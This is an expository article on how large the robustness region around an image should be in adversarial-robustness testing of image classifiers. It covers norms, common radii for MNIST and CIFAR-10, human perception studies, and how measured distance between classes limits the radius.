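# How large the robustness region around an image should be, and how overlap between classes limits it

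## The region around an input and what its size assumes

An image classifier is a program that takes an image and returns one class from a fixed list, such as the ten digits. Most are neural networks, which compute a score for every class and return the one with the highest. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and his co-authors showed that a change too small to matter to a person can make an otherwise accurate network return a different class. Researchers call the altered images adversarial examples, though they still disagree on how to define the term.

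The usual test of a classifier's robustness starts with an image whose class is known. The tester chooses a distance and checks whether the classifier assigns that class to every image within that distance of the original. These images make up the robustness region. Passing the test on a very small region is easy and reveals little, but a very large region includes images that belong to other classes, which the classifier must misclassify to pass.

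### Pixels, norms and radii

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. An image from MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, has 28 by 28 grey pixels, giving 784 numbers, each between 0 and 1. An image from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, giving 3,072 numbers. Image files usually store brightness in whole steps from 0 to 255, and dividing by 255 gives the scale from 0 to 1. A change of 8/255 is therefore eight steps of brightness, or about 0.031 on that scale.

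A change to an image is a list of the amounts to add to each value, and a norm turns that list into a single number that measures the size of the change. The literature mostly uses three norms. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one value. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change, the square root of the sum of the squared amounts. The ℓ0 norm, which is called a norm although it isn't strictly one, counts the pixels that changed.

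Different norms can rank the same two changes in opposite orders. Adding 0.1 to all 784 values of a digit has size 0.1 in ℓ∞, 2.8 in ℓ2 and 784 in ℓ0. Turning 20 black pixels fully white has size 1 in ℓ∞, about 4.5 in ℓ2 and 20 in ℓ0. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, give an example in which changing 20 pixels turns an image of a handwritten 3 into an image of a 5. A claim of robustness is therefore incomplete without a norm and a radius, and Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, includes both in the definition of an adversarial example.

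The robustness region around an image x is B(x, ε) = {x′ : ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε}. The number ε is its radius, the largest allowed distance from the centre. The region's diameter is 2ε, because two images can each lie ε from the centre in opposite directions. Vehicle is a language in which engineers specify what a network must do. Its tutorial, *Proving Neural Network Robustness*, also requires x′ to be a valid image, with every value between 0 and 1.

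Under ℓ∞, the region is a box in which each value can change independently by up to ε. The most common radius for CIFAR images under this norm is 8/255, according to *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026). The box's diameter is 16/255, about 0.063. Even counting only images that an ordinary file can store, such a box can hold 17^3,072 of them, a number with almost 3,800 digits.

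### Robust accuracy and its two bounds

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) distinguish two easily confused properties. A classifier is robust at x if it gives the same answer throughout B(x, ε), and "astute" at x if that answer is also correct. A classifier that answers "cat" to everything is robust at every image and every radius but is useless. The score worth reporting is therefore the share of test images at which the classifier is astute. Most of the literature calls this share robust accuracy and the remaining share robust error.

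A region contains too many images to check one by one. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) note in *RobustBench*, a public ranking of robust classifiers, that computing robust accuracy exactly is NP-hard for the usual norms even when the network has a single layer, so exact methods do not scale to large networks. Two approximate methods instead bound robust accuracy, one from above and one from below.

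An attack searches the region for an image that the classifier gets wrong. Finding one shows that the classifier is not robust on that region, but a failed search doesn't prove that it is, since a better search might have succeeded. The share of images for which an attack fails is therefore an upper bound on robust accuracy. A certificate is a proof that no image in the region changes the classifier's answer. Most proof methods analyse a looser approximation of the network that is easier to reason about, so they sometimes fail on regions where the network is robust, which makes the certified share a lower bound on robust accuracy.

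Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, report both bounds on robust accuracy for one CIFAR-10 network at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255. The network still classified 68.39% of the images correctly under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, and a verifier proved 65.08% of them robust, so the true figure lies between the two. A second network, used to help train the first, scored higher under AutoAttack, at 72.41%. However, the verifier could not settle any of the first ten images for that network within its limit of 1,000 seconds, and the certified share was about zero. The second network's true robust accuracy may be close to 72% or well below it.

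Robust accuracy also depends on the radius ε, and *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) recommends reporting the whole curve of robust accuracy against ε instead of one point on it. The curve can never rise as ε grows, because a larger region contains every smaller one around the same image. When it falls, the classifier may be making mistakes, or the region may have grown to include images whose correct label is different, and neither an attack nor a certificate distinguishes between these causes.

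### The assumption about labels

A robust-accuracy score applies the central image's label to the whole region. This is fair only if every image in the region has the same true label as the centre, meaning the class that competent human judges would give it. Croce and colleagues say they use radii from the literature that earlier researchers chose with this condition in mind. Tramèr and colleagues state the assumption directly beneath their definition of a norm-bounded adversarial example. Kim, Parviainen and Malde (2020), in *Measuring Adversarial Robustness using a Voronoi-Epsilon Adversary*, point out that ordinary practice implicitly makes a stronger assumption, that one value of ε suits every image in the dataset.

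Choosing a radius assumes that every image within it has the same correct label as the central image. This assumption concerns how people would label the images, so results about a network can't confirm it. Attacks and certificates both take the central label as correct for the whole region. If the radius is so large that the region includes images from another class, a certificate proves that the classifier will mislabel those images.

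A tiny radius would keep the assumption safe, but Kim and colleagues point out that a small ε leaves everything outside the region untested, and an attacker can make changes larger than ε. They cite experiments in which Ghiasi and colleagues fooled certified models with changes that were large in norm but barely affected the meaning of the image. This is a reason to increase the radius, which raises the question of what limits it.

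### Three distances

Suppose an input is a single number instead of an image, and the dataset holds two examples, one of class A at 0 and one of class B at 1. Kim and colleagues use a similar illustration in two dimensions, with points of two classes one unit apart. For three radii, the table gives the best robust accuracy any classifier could reach on the two examples, and the best ordinary accuracy a classifier with that robust accuracy could reach.

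| Radius ε | Region around A | Region around B | Best robust accuracy | Ordinary accuracy alongside it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | −0.4 to 0.4 | 0.6 to 1.4 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.6 | −0.6 to 0.6 | 0.4 to 1.6 | 50% | 100% |
| 1.1 | −1.1 to 1.1 | −0.1 to 2.1 | 50% | 50% |

At 0.4 the regions are apart, and a classifier that switches from A to B at 0.5 is right throughout both.

At a radius of 0.6, neither region reaches the other example, but both contain the stretch from 0.4 to 0.6. No classifier can be right throughout both regions, because it would have to answer both A and B in that stretch. A classifier that switches from A to B at 0.7 is right everywhere around A and still classifies B itself correctly, so its ordinary accuracy is unaffected. One that switches at 0.5 also classifies both examples correctly, but its robust accuracy is zero.

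At a radius of 1.1, each region contains the other example. To be right throughout the region around A, a classifier must answer A everywhere in it, including at the point at 1, which is labeled B in the dataset. Robustness at this radius therefore reduces ordinary accuracy.

The two thresholds carry over to images. If an example of another class lies within ε of x, a classifier cannot be both robust at x and correct on that example. If the example lies within 2ε, the regions around the two images overlap. Under ℓ∞ or ℓ2, the image halfway between them lies in both regions, and under ℓ0, so does an image that takes half of the differing pixels from each. *Lower Bounds on Cross-Entropy Loss in the Presence of Test-time Adversaries* (2021) turns this into a calculation for two classes using a "conflict graph", which joins two examples of opposite classes with a line whenever their regions intersect.

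Conversely, Yang and colleagues prove that a classifier can be both robust and accurate if the data are r-separated, meaning that examples of different classes are always at least 2r apart. Their classifier assigns each input to the class with the nearest example. If an example of class A is moved by some ε smaller than r, it is still within ε of class A and at least 2r − ε from every other class. Since 2r − ε is greater than ε, the answer stays A. (At exactly r, two regions can touch at a point, and the answer there is a tie.) The proof does not guarantee that training a network will find such a classifier.

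Both thresholds depend only on examples that somebody has collected. A third distance does not. Tramèr and colleagues imagine an oracle O that gives any image its true label, or the mark ⊥ for "garbage" if people would not assign it to any class. They then define, for an image x with label y,

ε*(x) = min {‖Δ‖ : O(x + Δ) ∉ {y, ⊥}}.

The label-change distance is the size of the smallest change to an image that makes people see a different class. If the region's radius ε exceeds this distance, the region contains an image that people would label differently, even if no dataset includes that image.

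Suppose people label everything on the line below 0.3 as A and everything from 0.3 upwards as B. Then ε* is 0.3 for the example at 0 and 0.7 for the example at 1. According to the table, a classifier can reach 100% robust accuracy at a radius of 0.4. One that switches at 0.5 does so, even though it disagrees with people about every input from 0.3 up to 0.5. A classifier that switches at 0.3 scores only 50%, despite agreeing with people everywhere. This problem can't be detected from the two data points alone. If people instead refused to label anything between 0.3 and 0.6, ε* for the example at 0 would rise to 0.6. The region of radius 0.4 around it would then include some inputs with no true label, and there would be no basis for requiring the classifier to answer A on them.

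The distance from x to the nearest example of another class in the dataset is only an upper bound on ε*(x), because an image outside the dataset may be closer and also have a different label. The assumption about labels can therefore fail at a given radius even when the dataset is well separated at that radius, as the standard datasets mostly are.

### Two meanings of "overlap"

Papers on robustness use "overlap" between classes in two senses. In one, the same input can belong to two classes. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (Zhang and Sun, 2024) shows a photograph that looks like a cat but might be the back of a dog. If seven in ten such photographs show cats, the best answer is "cat", which is wrong three times in ten. Averaged over all inputs, this unavoidable error is the Bayes error, which is the lowest ordinary error any classifier could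 have and does not depend on the radius.

In the other sense of overlap, inputs from two classes have certain labels but lie so close together that their robustness regions meet. The regions around the examples at 0 and 1 meet only when the radius ε is at least 0.5. Shrinking ε removes this overlap, but no radius can settle the label of the image that may show a cat or a dog.

### The problem as Fawzi and colleagues put it in 2015

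Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) gave an early and unusually plain statement of the difficulty in an appendix to *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*. They start with a region around x, set by a norm N and a radius η, that is valid in the sense that a human observer would put every image in it in the same class as x. This region depends on the dataset and not on any classifier. They call a classifier "not robust" at x if its answer changes at some point inside a valid region. If the region is not valid, a changed answer is no evidence of a fault. They then ask how to choose N and η so that the region is guaranteed to be valid, and they find only proxies.

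Szegedy and co-authors measured their changes in ℓ2 and judged by eye that they were small. Goodfellow and co-authors used ℓ∞ and argued that a change smaller than one brightness step, the precision of the pixels, cannot alter the class. In practice they used far larger changes on MNIST, whose digits are almost purely black and white. Fawzi and colleagues took the ℓ2 distance from each training image to the nearest one of the opposite class, averaged these distances to get κ, and set η to κ/10.

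The rule usefully starts from the data, but it does not guarantee that the label stays the same within the region. Because κ is an average, some pairs can be much closer together. If κ is 10, the radius is 1, and two images of opposite classes 0.8 apart would fall inside each other's regions without the average revealing it. They assume the factor of ten as a safety margin rather than deriving it, and they acknowledge that all these choices are proxies for perceptibility and class change.

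Goodfellow argued against ℓ2 on MNIST because a region of radius 3.96 contained both a natural 3 and a natural 7, while attempts to change one digit into another failed within the ℓ∞ region of radius 3.96/28, about 0.14. Fawzi and colleagues answer that the ℓ∞ region contains fewer images of other digits because it is a tiny part of the ℓ2 region. Giving both regions the same volume would raise the ℓ∞ radius to about 0.3. They still expect ℓ∞ to be the better choice for near-binary digits.

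They add that ℓ2 might be the better choice for some images that are not near-binary. To show that this can happen, they build a toy case from drawings of a basketball, a soccer ball and an umbrella in white and pale grey. No pixel value differs by as much as 0.11 between any two of the drawings, so an ℓ∞ region of radius 0.11 around the basketball contains the soccer ball. An ℓ2 region of equal volume excludes it. They conclude that the right norm depends strongly on the application, and do not claim that ℓ2 is better in general.

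## Choosing a distance measure and a first radius

Fawzi and colleagues found no rule that guarantees a valid region, so researchers have chosen radii on other grounds. Some base the radius on the precision of pixel values, some on what people can see, and some on what an attacker could do, although real attackers often face no limit that can be expressed as a radius. Many reuse the radius from earlier papers. For photographs, pixel precision supports a radius of less than 1/255, while the usual choice for CIFAR-10 is 8/255.

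### The precision of pixel values

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argue in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that a classifier has no good reason to respond to a pixel change smaller than one brightness step, because an ordinary image file could not record it. They limit this argument to problems with well-separated classes.

Only one of their experiments uses a radius of about this size. They attacked a network using a photograph from ImageNet, a collection of photographs usually sorted into 1,000 classes. A radius of 0.007, which is one brightness step on that network's scale, changed the network's answer.

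On MNIST they used 0.25, or about 64 brightness steps, for a different reason. Each pixel is roughly either "ink" or "no ink", so a black or white pixel can move by 0.25 without crossing the midpoint, and people can still read the digits easily. This reasoning doesn't extend to photographs because it depends on the images being nearly binary. For CIFAR-10 they used 0.1, but on preprocessed images whose values had a standard deviation of about 0.5, so this 0.1 is not a tenth of the brightness range.

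### What people notice

Many papers describe adversarial examples as visually indistinguishable from the originals. Zhang and Evans (2018), in *Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples*, say that visual indistinguishability is hard to define rigorously and use the most popular substitute, a limit on the ℓ∞ norm. Two studies have since measured how often people notice changes at particular ℓ∞ radii.

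Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, asked 330 people recruited online to judge whether each of 50 bird images had been altered. The images were ten original photographs and copies of each attacked at 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. Participants first saw sample images altered at 1/255 and 8/255. They did poorly at 1/255 and 2/255, but a majority spotted the changes at 4/255, and over 80% did at 8/255. People would probably notice less in everyday viewing, since these participants were looking for changes and saw several versions of the same photograph.

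In *An h-Space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-Shot Personalization*, Xu, Kamath and colleagues (2025) slightly altered portraits of a person so that an image generator trained on them would fail to reproduce that person. At each radius, 26 volunteers saw 30 side-by-side pairs of original and altered portraits and answered that the first was altered, the second was altered, or the two were the same. They were correct 35% of the time at 4/255, 60.8% at 8/255 and 88.3% at 16/255.

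Xu and colleagues treat 35% as chance level because the question had three possible answers. That would be right if people who saw no difference picked an answer at random, but they should answer "the same", which was always scored as wrong. A group that noticed nothing could therefore have scored close to zero, and some of the 35% may be real detections.

For a change that people rarely notice, the bird study supports a radius of about 2/255, and the portrait study might support 4/255. Both studies used photographs much larger than CIFAR-10's 32 by 32 pixels, so neither gives a threshold for that dataset. Redgrave and Czajka conclude that attacks at 8/255 may be too noticeable to count as truly successful.

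Neither study asked people which bird or whose face they saw, so the results show which changes people notice but not whether the true label survives at any of these radii. Someone can notice grain across a picture of a sparrow and still see a sparrow, so the distance at which the label changes could be far larger than the smallest change people notice.

*Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) reports a behavioural experiment on the smallest image differences people can see. None of the distance measures it tested matched people's judgements, including distances between a neural network's internal representations of two images. The 3-norm, which cubes the changes where ℓ2 squares them, came closest, but its fit varied considerably.

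*Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) is more encouraging about LPIPS, a learned distance that also compares a network's internal responses. LPIPS distance correlated well with how visible the changes were across several kinds of attack, each at three strengths. But a measure can track visibility across attacks and still miss the point at which a particular change becomes noticeable. Matching human labels is even harder, since Tramèr and colleagues prove that a distance that matches them is as hard to build as a perfect classifier.

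### What an attacker can do

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, ask what a real attacker would be free to do. They distinguish five cases:

- The attacker receives an input and must make a change that people cannot detect.
- The attacker receives an input and may change it visibly, provided its content survives.
- The attacker may submit any input that looks genuine to a person.
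- The attacker may submit any input with the required content, such as an advertisement or working malware.
- The attacker may submit anything.

Gilmer and colleagues searched for a real system whose attacker would need undetectable changes and found no compelling example. A pirate streaming a boxing match can crop the picture or film a television screen, because viewers will tolerate it. A spammer writes the message from scratch, so there is no original image to measure a distance from. A thief trying to unlock a stolen phone by face recognition does not care how the input looks. Gilmer and colleagues also observe that knocking a stop sign over always works and is easier than the popular scenario of subtly altering it.

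A small region under one of the usual norms is a poor fit even for undetectable changes. Gilmer and colleagues point out that shifting a picture by one pixel is hard to see but is usually a large change in any of these norms. *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* (Sharif, Bauer and Reiter, 2018) reports distances for two CIFAR-10 images that other researchers had shifted and rotated slightly. The changes measured at least 0.87 in ℓ∞, out of a maximum of 1, and at least 15.83 in ℓ2, out of a maximum of 55.43.

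Enlarging the region doesn't solve this, as Gilmer and colleagues show on MNIST. They attacked a classifier that Aleksander Madry and co-authors had trained for an ℓ∞ radius of 0.3, and which nobody had yet broken within that radius. They changed only background pixels more than two steps from the digit's bright strokes. The digits remained readable, but the classifier got none of them right. Any region large enough to include these changes would also have contained images of other digits, so the correct label could not have been constant across it.

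Gilmer and colleagues do see a use for the norm-bounded region: it lets researchers label new inputs automatically, because an image close enough to a labelled one can take the same label. Goodfellow, a co-author, had meant it as a toy problem that would be easy to score, and hoped its solutions would carry over to harder problems. Gilmer and colleagues report that so far the solutions have not carried over. This use of the region doesn't require a realistic attacker, but it does require a radius within which the true label stays the same.

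### Radii in common use

Two defences can be compared fairly only at the same norm and radius, so new papers tend to keep the radii of earlier ones. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) describes how research on these defences began with MNIST as a toy benchmark and moved to CIFAR-10 and ImageNet once MNIST seemed close to solved.

The table lists common radii. The last column converts each radius to the other norm, assuming that every pixel value changes by the same amount and that ImageNet images are 224 by 224 pixels.

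| Dataset | Norm | Common radius | Where it came from | In the other norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ℓ∞ | 0.3, sometimes 0.4 | 0.25 in Goodfellow and colleagues, then 0.3 in Madry and co-authors | 8.4 |
| MNIST | ℓ2 | 2, less settled | Training by Madry and co-authors' method | 0.07 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ | 8/255, or 2/255 in work on proofs | Madry and co-authors (8/255), early work on certified training (2/255) | 1.74, or 0.435 |
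| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2 | 0.5 | Earlier papers, then the RobustBench ranking | 2.3/255 |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞ | 4/255 | Earlier papers, then the RobustBench ranking | 6.1 |
| ImageNet | ℓ2 | 3, less settled | Publicly released robust networks | 2/255 |

The 2026 papers already mentioned show that both CIFAR-10 radii under ℓ∞ are still in use. Tramèr and colleagues cite two attempts to train CIFAR-10 networks for a much larger radius, 32/255. At that radius, other researchers could gradually turn images of one class into another.

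A radius chosen for comparability with earlier work is only as well justified as it was when first used. The "ink or no ink" argument gives some support to a radius of 0.3 on MNIST, but none to 8/255 on colour photographs. A radius of 8/255 is also eight times what pixel precision allows, and most people in both detection studies noticed changes of that size.

### Converting between norms

Suppose a change δ affects d values, each by at most ε. Its ℓ2 length is then

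‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + … + δ_d²) ≤ √(d·ε²) = ε√d.

The ℓ2 length of a change reaches ε√d only when every value moves by the full ε. For CIFAR-10, d is 3,072 and √d is about 55.43. A change of at most 8/255 per value can therefore have a length of up to 1.74, and a change of at most 2/255 per value can have a length of up to 0.435. Most changes are shorter. If each value moves by a random amount between −8/255 and 8/255, the length is about 1.0.

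Even with the formula, ℓ∞ and ℓ2 regions are not interchangeable. An ℓ2 region of radius 0.5 includes a change of 0.5 to a single value, which is about 127 brightness steps and far outside an ℓ∞ region of 8/255. That ℓ∞ region includes changes of length 1.74, which are well outside the ℓ2 region. We can therefore conclude little about one region from a proof of robustness for the other. Robustness at 8/255 in ℓ∞ guarantees robustness in ℓ2 only up to a radius of 0.031, and robustness at 0.5 in ℓ2 guarantees robustness in ℓ∞ only up to about 2.3/255.

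*Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) reports, for each trained network it tested, the average size of the smallest image changes its attack found that fooled the network.

| Network | Smallest change in ℓ∞ | Smallest change in ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary training | 0.066 | 1.00 |
| MNIST, trained against ℓ∞ attacks | 0.326 | 1.12 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 0.006 | 0.21 |
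| CIFAR-10, trained against ℓ∞ attacks | 0.024 | 0.73 |

On MNIST, training against ℓ∞ attacks made the network about five times as robust in ℓ∞ but barely helped in ℓ2. On CIFAR-10, the same training improved robustness in both. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network failed at an average perturbation of about 1.5/255, so even a radius of 2/255 is a demanding test for a network without special training.

### Noise and a change of object at the same distance

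A norm measures how much the pixel values change, regardless of what the change depicts. In an example from Tramèr and colleagues, replacing the goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple changes the image by 19 in ℓ2. Random noise of the same ℓ2 size, spread over the whole photograph, is imperceptible. Any ℓ2 region around the photograph that includes the noise also includes the pineapple image, so a classifier that is robust across that region would have to label the pineapple a goldfinch.

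Tramèr and colleagues say the problem extends to ℓ∞, and cite an image from *Procedural Noise Adversarial Examples for Black-Box Attacks on Deep Convolutional Networks* (Co, de Maupeou and Muñoz-González, 2018). The image is a photograph of a tabby cat overlaid with the kind of pattern that graphics programs use to generate textures. With the overlay, the network's score for "tabby" fell from 0.706 to 0.157, and "shower curtain" became the top label, at 0.236. According to Tramèr and colleagues, a change of 16/255 was enough to make the cat look like a shower curtain print, while random noise of that size is meaningless.

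This is weaker evidence of a changed label than it first appears. The scores come from a classifier, and Co and colleagues present the image as a misclassified cat. Even the classifier gave its three cat classes a combined 0.354, more than it gave "shower curtain". The example shows that a pattern and random noise can have the same ℓ∞ size and very different effects, but it doesn't show whether people would call the picture a shower curtain.

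Sharif and colleagues recruited 399 participants and had each choose one of ten classes for 25 images. One group saw original images. The other two groups saw altered images that fooled a neural network. Both sets were changed by the same or nearly the same amount, but in different ways. For CIFAR-10, an algorithm made one set as similar as possible to the originals, by a standard measure of image structure, and the other as different as possible. For MNIST, an existing attack produced one set, and a team member edited the other by hand to mislead people.

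| Images and size of change | Accuracy on originals | Changed to look similar | Changed to look different |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ of 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 of 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| MNIST, 4% to 5% of pixels on average | 95% | 97% | 3% |

In the CIFAR-10 results, changing each value by at most 0.1 moves an image at most 5.54 in ℓ2, so every image in the first row was closer to its original in ℓ2 than those in the second. People still did worst on images from the first row.

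A wrong answer in this study doesn't always mean that people saw another class, because participants had to pick one of the ten even if the picture looked like nothing in particular. Their average confidence was about 3 out of 5 on the CIFAR-10 images changed to look different, compared with more than 4 on the originals, so some were probably guessing. In Tramèr and colleagues' terms, such an image may have no true label rather than a new one. The hand-edited digits are much clearer evidence, because participants' confidence averaged 4.19 and the majority chose the original digit for none of the 75 images.

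The CIFAR-10 radii in the study are also unusually large. Sharif and colleagues cite Goodfellow's paper for 0.1, but they apply it to pixel values between 0 and 1, where it equals 25.5/255, about three times the usual 8/255. Their ℓ2 radius of 6, which they chose by experiment, is twelve times the usual 0.5. They acknowledge that it may be impossible to fool people at lower thresholds. Their results therefore do not show that 8/255 is too large, although some CIFAR-10 images attacked at that radius no longer show their original class.

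## Measuring how far apart the classes are in a dataset

Choosing a radius based on pixel precision, visibility or earlier papers does not account for how close the other classes are. Anyone with the labelled images can measure that distance. Yang and colleagues measured it for four datasets and concluded that the usual radii are small enough for a classifier to be both accurate and robust.

### From nearest neighbours to a radius

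The measurement takes four steps:

1. For each training image, find the closest training image with a different label, using the norm that defines the robustness region.
2. Take the smallest of these distances across the dataset.
3. Look at the closest pairs. If they are copies of one image, or have wrong labels, remove them and take the minimum again.
4. Halve the result to get the radius at which the regions around the closest pair meet.

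Yang and colleagues used an exact search to find the closest training images of different classes, measuring distance in ℓ∞. For CIFAR-10, this search covers about 1.1 billion pairs. They also measured the distance from each test image to the nearest training image of another class. Their datasets were MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographed house-number digits) and Restricted ImageNet (nine classes drawn from ImageNet).

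| Dataset | Smallest distance between training images | Smallest distance from test to training images | Half the first distance | Common radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.37 | 0.3, sometimes 0.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 27/255 | 8/255 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 12/255 | 8/255 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 23/255 | 4/255 (for ImageNet) |

Yang and colleagues describe the separation as three to seven times the typical radius. They compare the radius with the full distance between classes instead of half of it. Half the distance is 3.4 times the typical radius for CIFAR-10 and only 1.5 times for SVHN.

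They also used smaller radii than many other papers, 0.1 for MNIST and 0.005 (about 1.3/255) for Restricted ImageNet. At the more common MNIST radius of 0.3, the half-distance is only 1.2 times the radius. At 0.4, the regions around at least two training digits of different classes overlap, so no classifier can be robust at both. Such pairs are probably rare, since the average distance from a training digit to its nearest neighbour of another class is 0.990.

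### Duplicates and wrong labels

The figures for SVHN and Restricted ImageNet depend on the third step. Before any removals, the minimum distance between classes was zero in both datasets because each contained identical images with different labels.

In SVHN, one image appeared twice, labelled once as a 1 and once as a 5. The next closest pair also had the labels 1 and 5, and Yang and colleagues judged the 1 to be clearly mislabelled. Removing three of the 73,257 training images raised the minimum distance between classes to 0.094. In Restricted ImageNet, they set aside three pairs of duplicates, each labelled once as a cat and once as a dog, and two other very noisy images.

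*OCCAM* (Ding, Xu and Lakshmanan, 2025) counts such duplicates in samples of other datasets. It reports 4 among 40,000 images from Tiny ImageNet (a 200-class version of ImageNet), 8 among 40,000 from ImageNet, 3 among 20,000 from CIFAR-100 (which resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes), and none in CIFAR-10. The paper reasonably calls these datasets clean, but a single duplicate is enough to make the minimum distance between classes zero.

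Removing copying errors and wrong labels corrects the measurement, but images that people could reasonably put in either class are real overlap, and removing them would hide it. A picture labelled as both cat and dog might be a clerical mistake, or it might show both animals, so someone has to look at each pair before discarding it.

### Why separation allows a robust and accurate classifier

Half the smallest distance between images from different classes is the largest r for which the data are r-separated. Yang and colleagues' theorem guarantees that, for such data, picking the class with the nearest member gives a robust and accurate classifier. The theorem is about all the inputs that can occur in each class, not just a sample.

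The possible tie at exactly r matters if the radius is exactly half the measured distance. The smallest distance in CIFAR-10 is 54 brightness steps, so some image lies within 27 steps of both members of the closest pair, and no classifier can give it both labels. The largest whole-step radius that keeps all the regions apart is 26 steps, or 26/255.

The theorem doesn't show whether a neural network can be as robust and accurate as this classifier. To test this, Yang and colleagues trained standard networks with access to the test images. At 8/255, the networks reached 99.99% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 99.90% on SVHN. These figures come from attacks, so they are upper bounds, but they suggest that ordinary networks can fit these images robustly. Without access to the test images, their best CIFAR-10 network reached about 52% robust accuracy. Yang and colleagues attribute the gap to current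 training methods and conclude that the trade-off between robustness and accuracy is not inherent in the data.

A radius close to the half-distance can also require a larger network. In *The Cost of Robustness*, Kim, Moon and Yun (2025) study networks that must be correct throughout the region around every training example. For N examples with d values each, they construct a dataset for which the network's first layer must have at least ρ² × min(N − 1, d) units under ℓ2, where ρ is the radius divided by the half-distance. With as many examples and values as CIFAR-10, that is 31 units at ρ = 0.1, 768 at 0.5 and about 2,490 at 0.9. These figures are for a worst-case dataset, so CIFAR-10 itself may need fewer units.

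A much narrower network is enough for small radii. *Logarithmic Width Suffices for Robust Memorization* (2025) proves that the network's width need only grow with the logarithm of the number of examples. According to Kim, Moon and Yun, that result applies when ρ is at most 1/√d, which is less than 2% of the half-distance for images the size of CIFAR-10's.

### Why the half-distance is only a ceiling

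The theorem covers every input that can occur, but the measurement covers only collected images. Adding an image to a dataset can create a closer pair but can't move existing pairs further apart, so the minimum distance can only stay the same or fall. The measurements fit this pattern in all four datasets. Comparing training images with each other covers more pairs than comparing test images with training images, and it gives a smaller minimum distance.

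Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not imply perfect accuracy and robustness on the whole distribution. They argue that images of different classes may come close together in principle, but so rarely that the test sets contain no examples. This argument is fair if the aim is a high score on those test sets, but it does not help with choosing a region in which the true label stays the same, because an attacker can construct images that no dataset contains.

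*A combination of noise and bilateral filters* (2026) assumes that the classes are separate sets with a minimum distance between them, and counts a change as an adversarial attack only if it is smaller than half that distance. The paper notes that this simplification leaves out images that could belong to two classes or are inherently difficult to classify.

People can stop recognising an image well before it reaches another example in the dataset. Sharif and colleagues found CIFAR-10 images that most participants misidentified after a change of at most 0.1 in ℓ∞, just under the half-distance of 0.106.

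ℓ∞ also tends to produce large distances whether or not two images look different, because one very different pixel is enough. Two images are close in ℓ∞ only if they nearly agree at every pixel, which two separate photographs rarely do, even when they show the same kind of object.

Yang and colleagues ran a useful check on this by assigning labels at random and measuring again.

| Dataset | Smallest distance, real labels | Smallest distance, random labels | Average distance, real labels | Average distance, random labels |
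|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.231 | 0.990 | 0.902 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.125 | 0.479 | 0.476 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.012 | 0.264 | 0.259 |

The average here is the mean distance from a training image to its nearest neighbour with a different label. Yang and colleagues emphasise that the real labels give a larger minimum than random ones, as they do in all three datasets. But even with random labels, half the minimum is 0.116 for MNIST and 0.063 for CIFAR-10, above the radii they used, 0.1 and 0.031 (8/255), so both datasets would pass the separation test. Passing at 8/255 therefore shows mainly that CIFAR-10 images are far apart in ℓ∞, and very little about whether the correct label stays the same within that radius.

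On MNIST at a radius of 0.3, by contrast, the real labels pass and the random ones fail, so the separation there does reflect something about the classes.

### Other norms and the nearest-neighbour classifier

In *Adversarial Feature Alignment*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2024) repeated the measurement in several norms. They also tested a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each test image the label of the closest training image.

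| Dataset | Norm | Smallest distance between training images | Half of it | Common radius | Nearest-neighbour accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ℓ0 | 44 | 22 | – | 82.2% |
| MNIST | ℓ2 | 2.40 | 1.20 | 2 | 96.9% |
| MNIST | ℓ∞ | 0.737 | 0.37 | 0.3 | 78.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ0 | 816 | 408 | – | 27.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2 | 2.83 | 1.42 | 0.5 | 35.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ | 0.211 | 0.106 | 0.031 | 18.2% |

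(The accuracies come from the paper's appendix. A table in its main text lists the corresponding error rates under the heading "accuracy".)

The common ℓ2 radius of 2 for MNIST is well above the half-distance of 1.20, so some regions of different classes overlap. For CIFAR-10, the usual ℓ2 radius of 0.5 is about a third of the half-distance. The ℓ0 result for MNIST is another reason to treat the half-distance as an upper limit, because a change smaller than the half-distance can still turn one digit into another. Training digits of different classes differ in at least 44 pixels, which gives a half-distance of 22, yet Tramèr and colleagues turned a 3 into a 5 by changing 20 pixels.

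The smallest distance also depends on which classes are compared. On CIFAR-10, Park and colleagues found that it ranged from 0.211 to 0.412 in ℓ∞. On MNIST, *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss* (2023) reports that 4 and 9, and 7 and 9, are by far the hardest pairs of digits to tell apart under ℓ2 attacks of radius 3.

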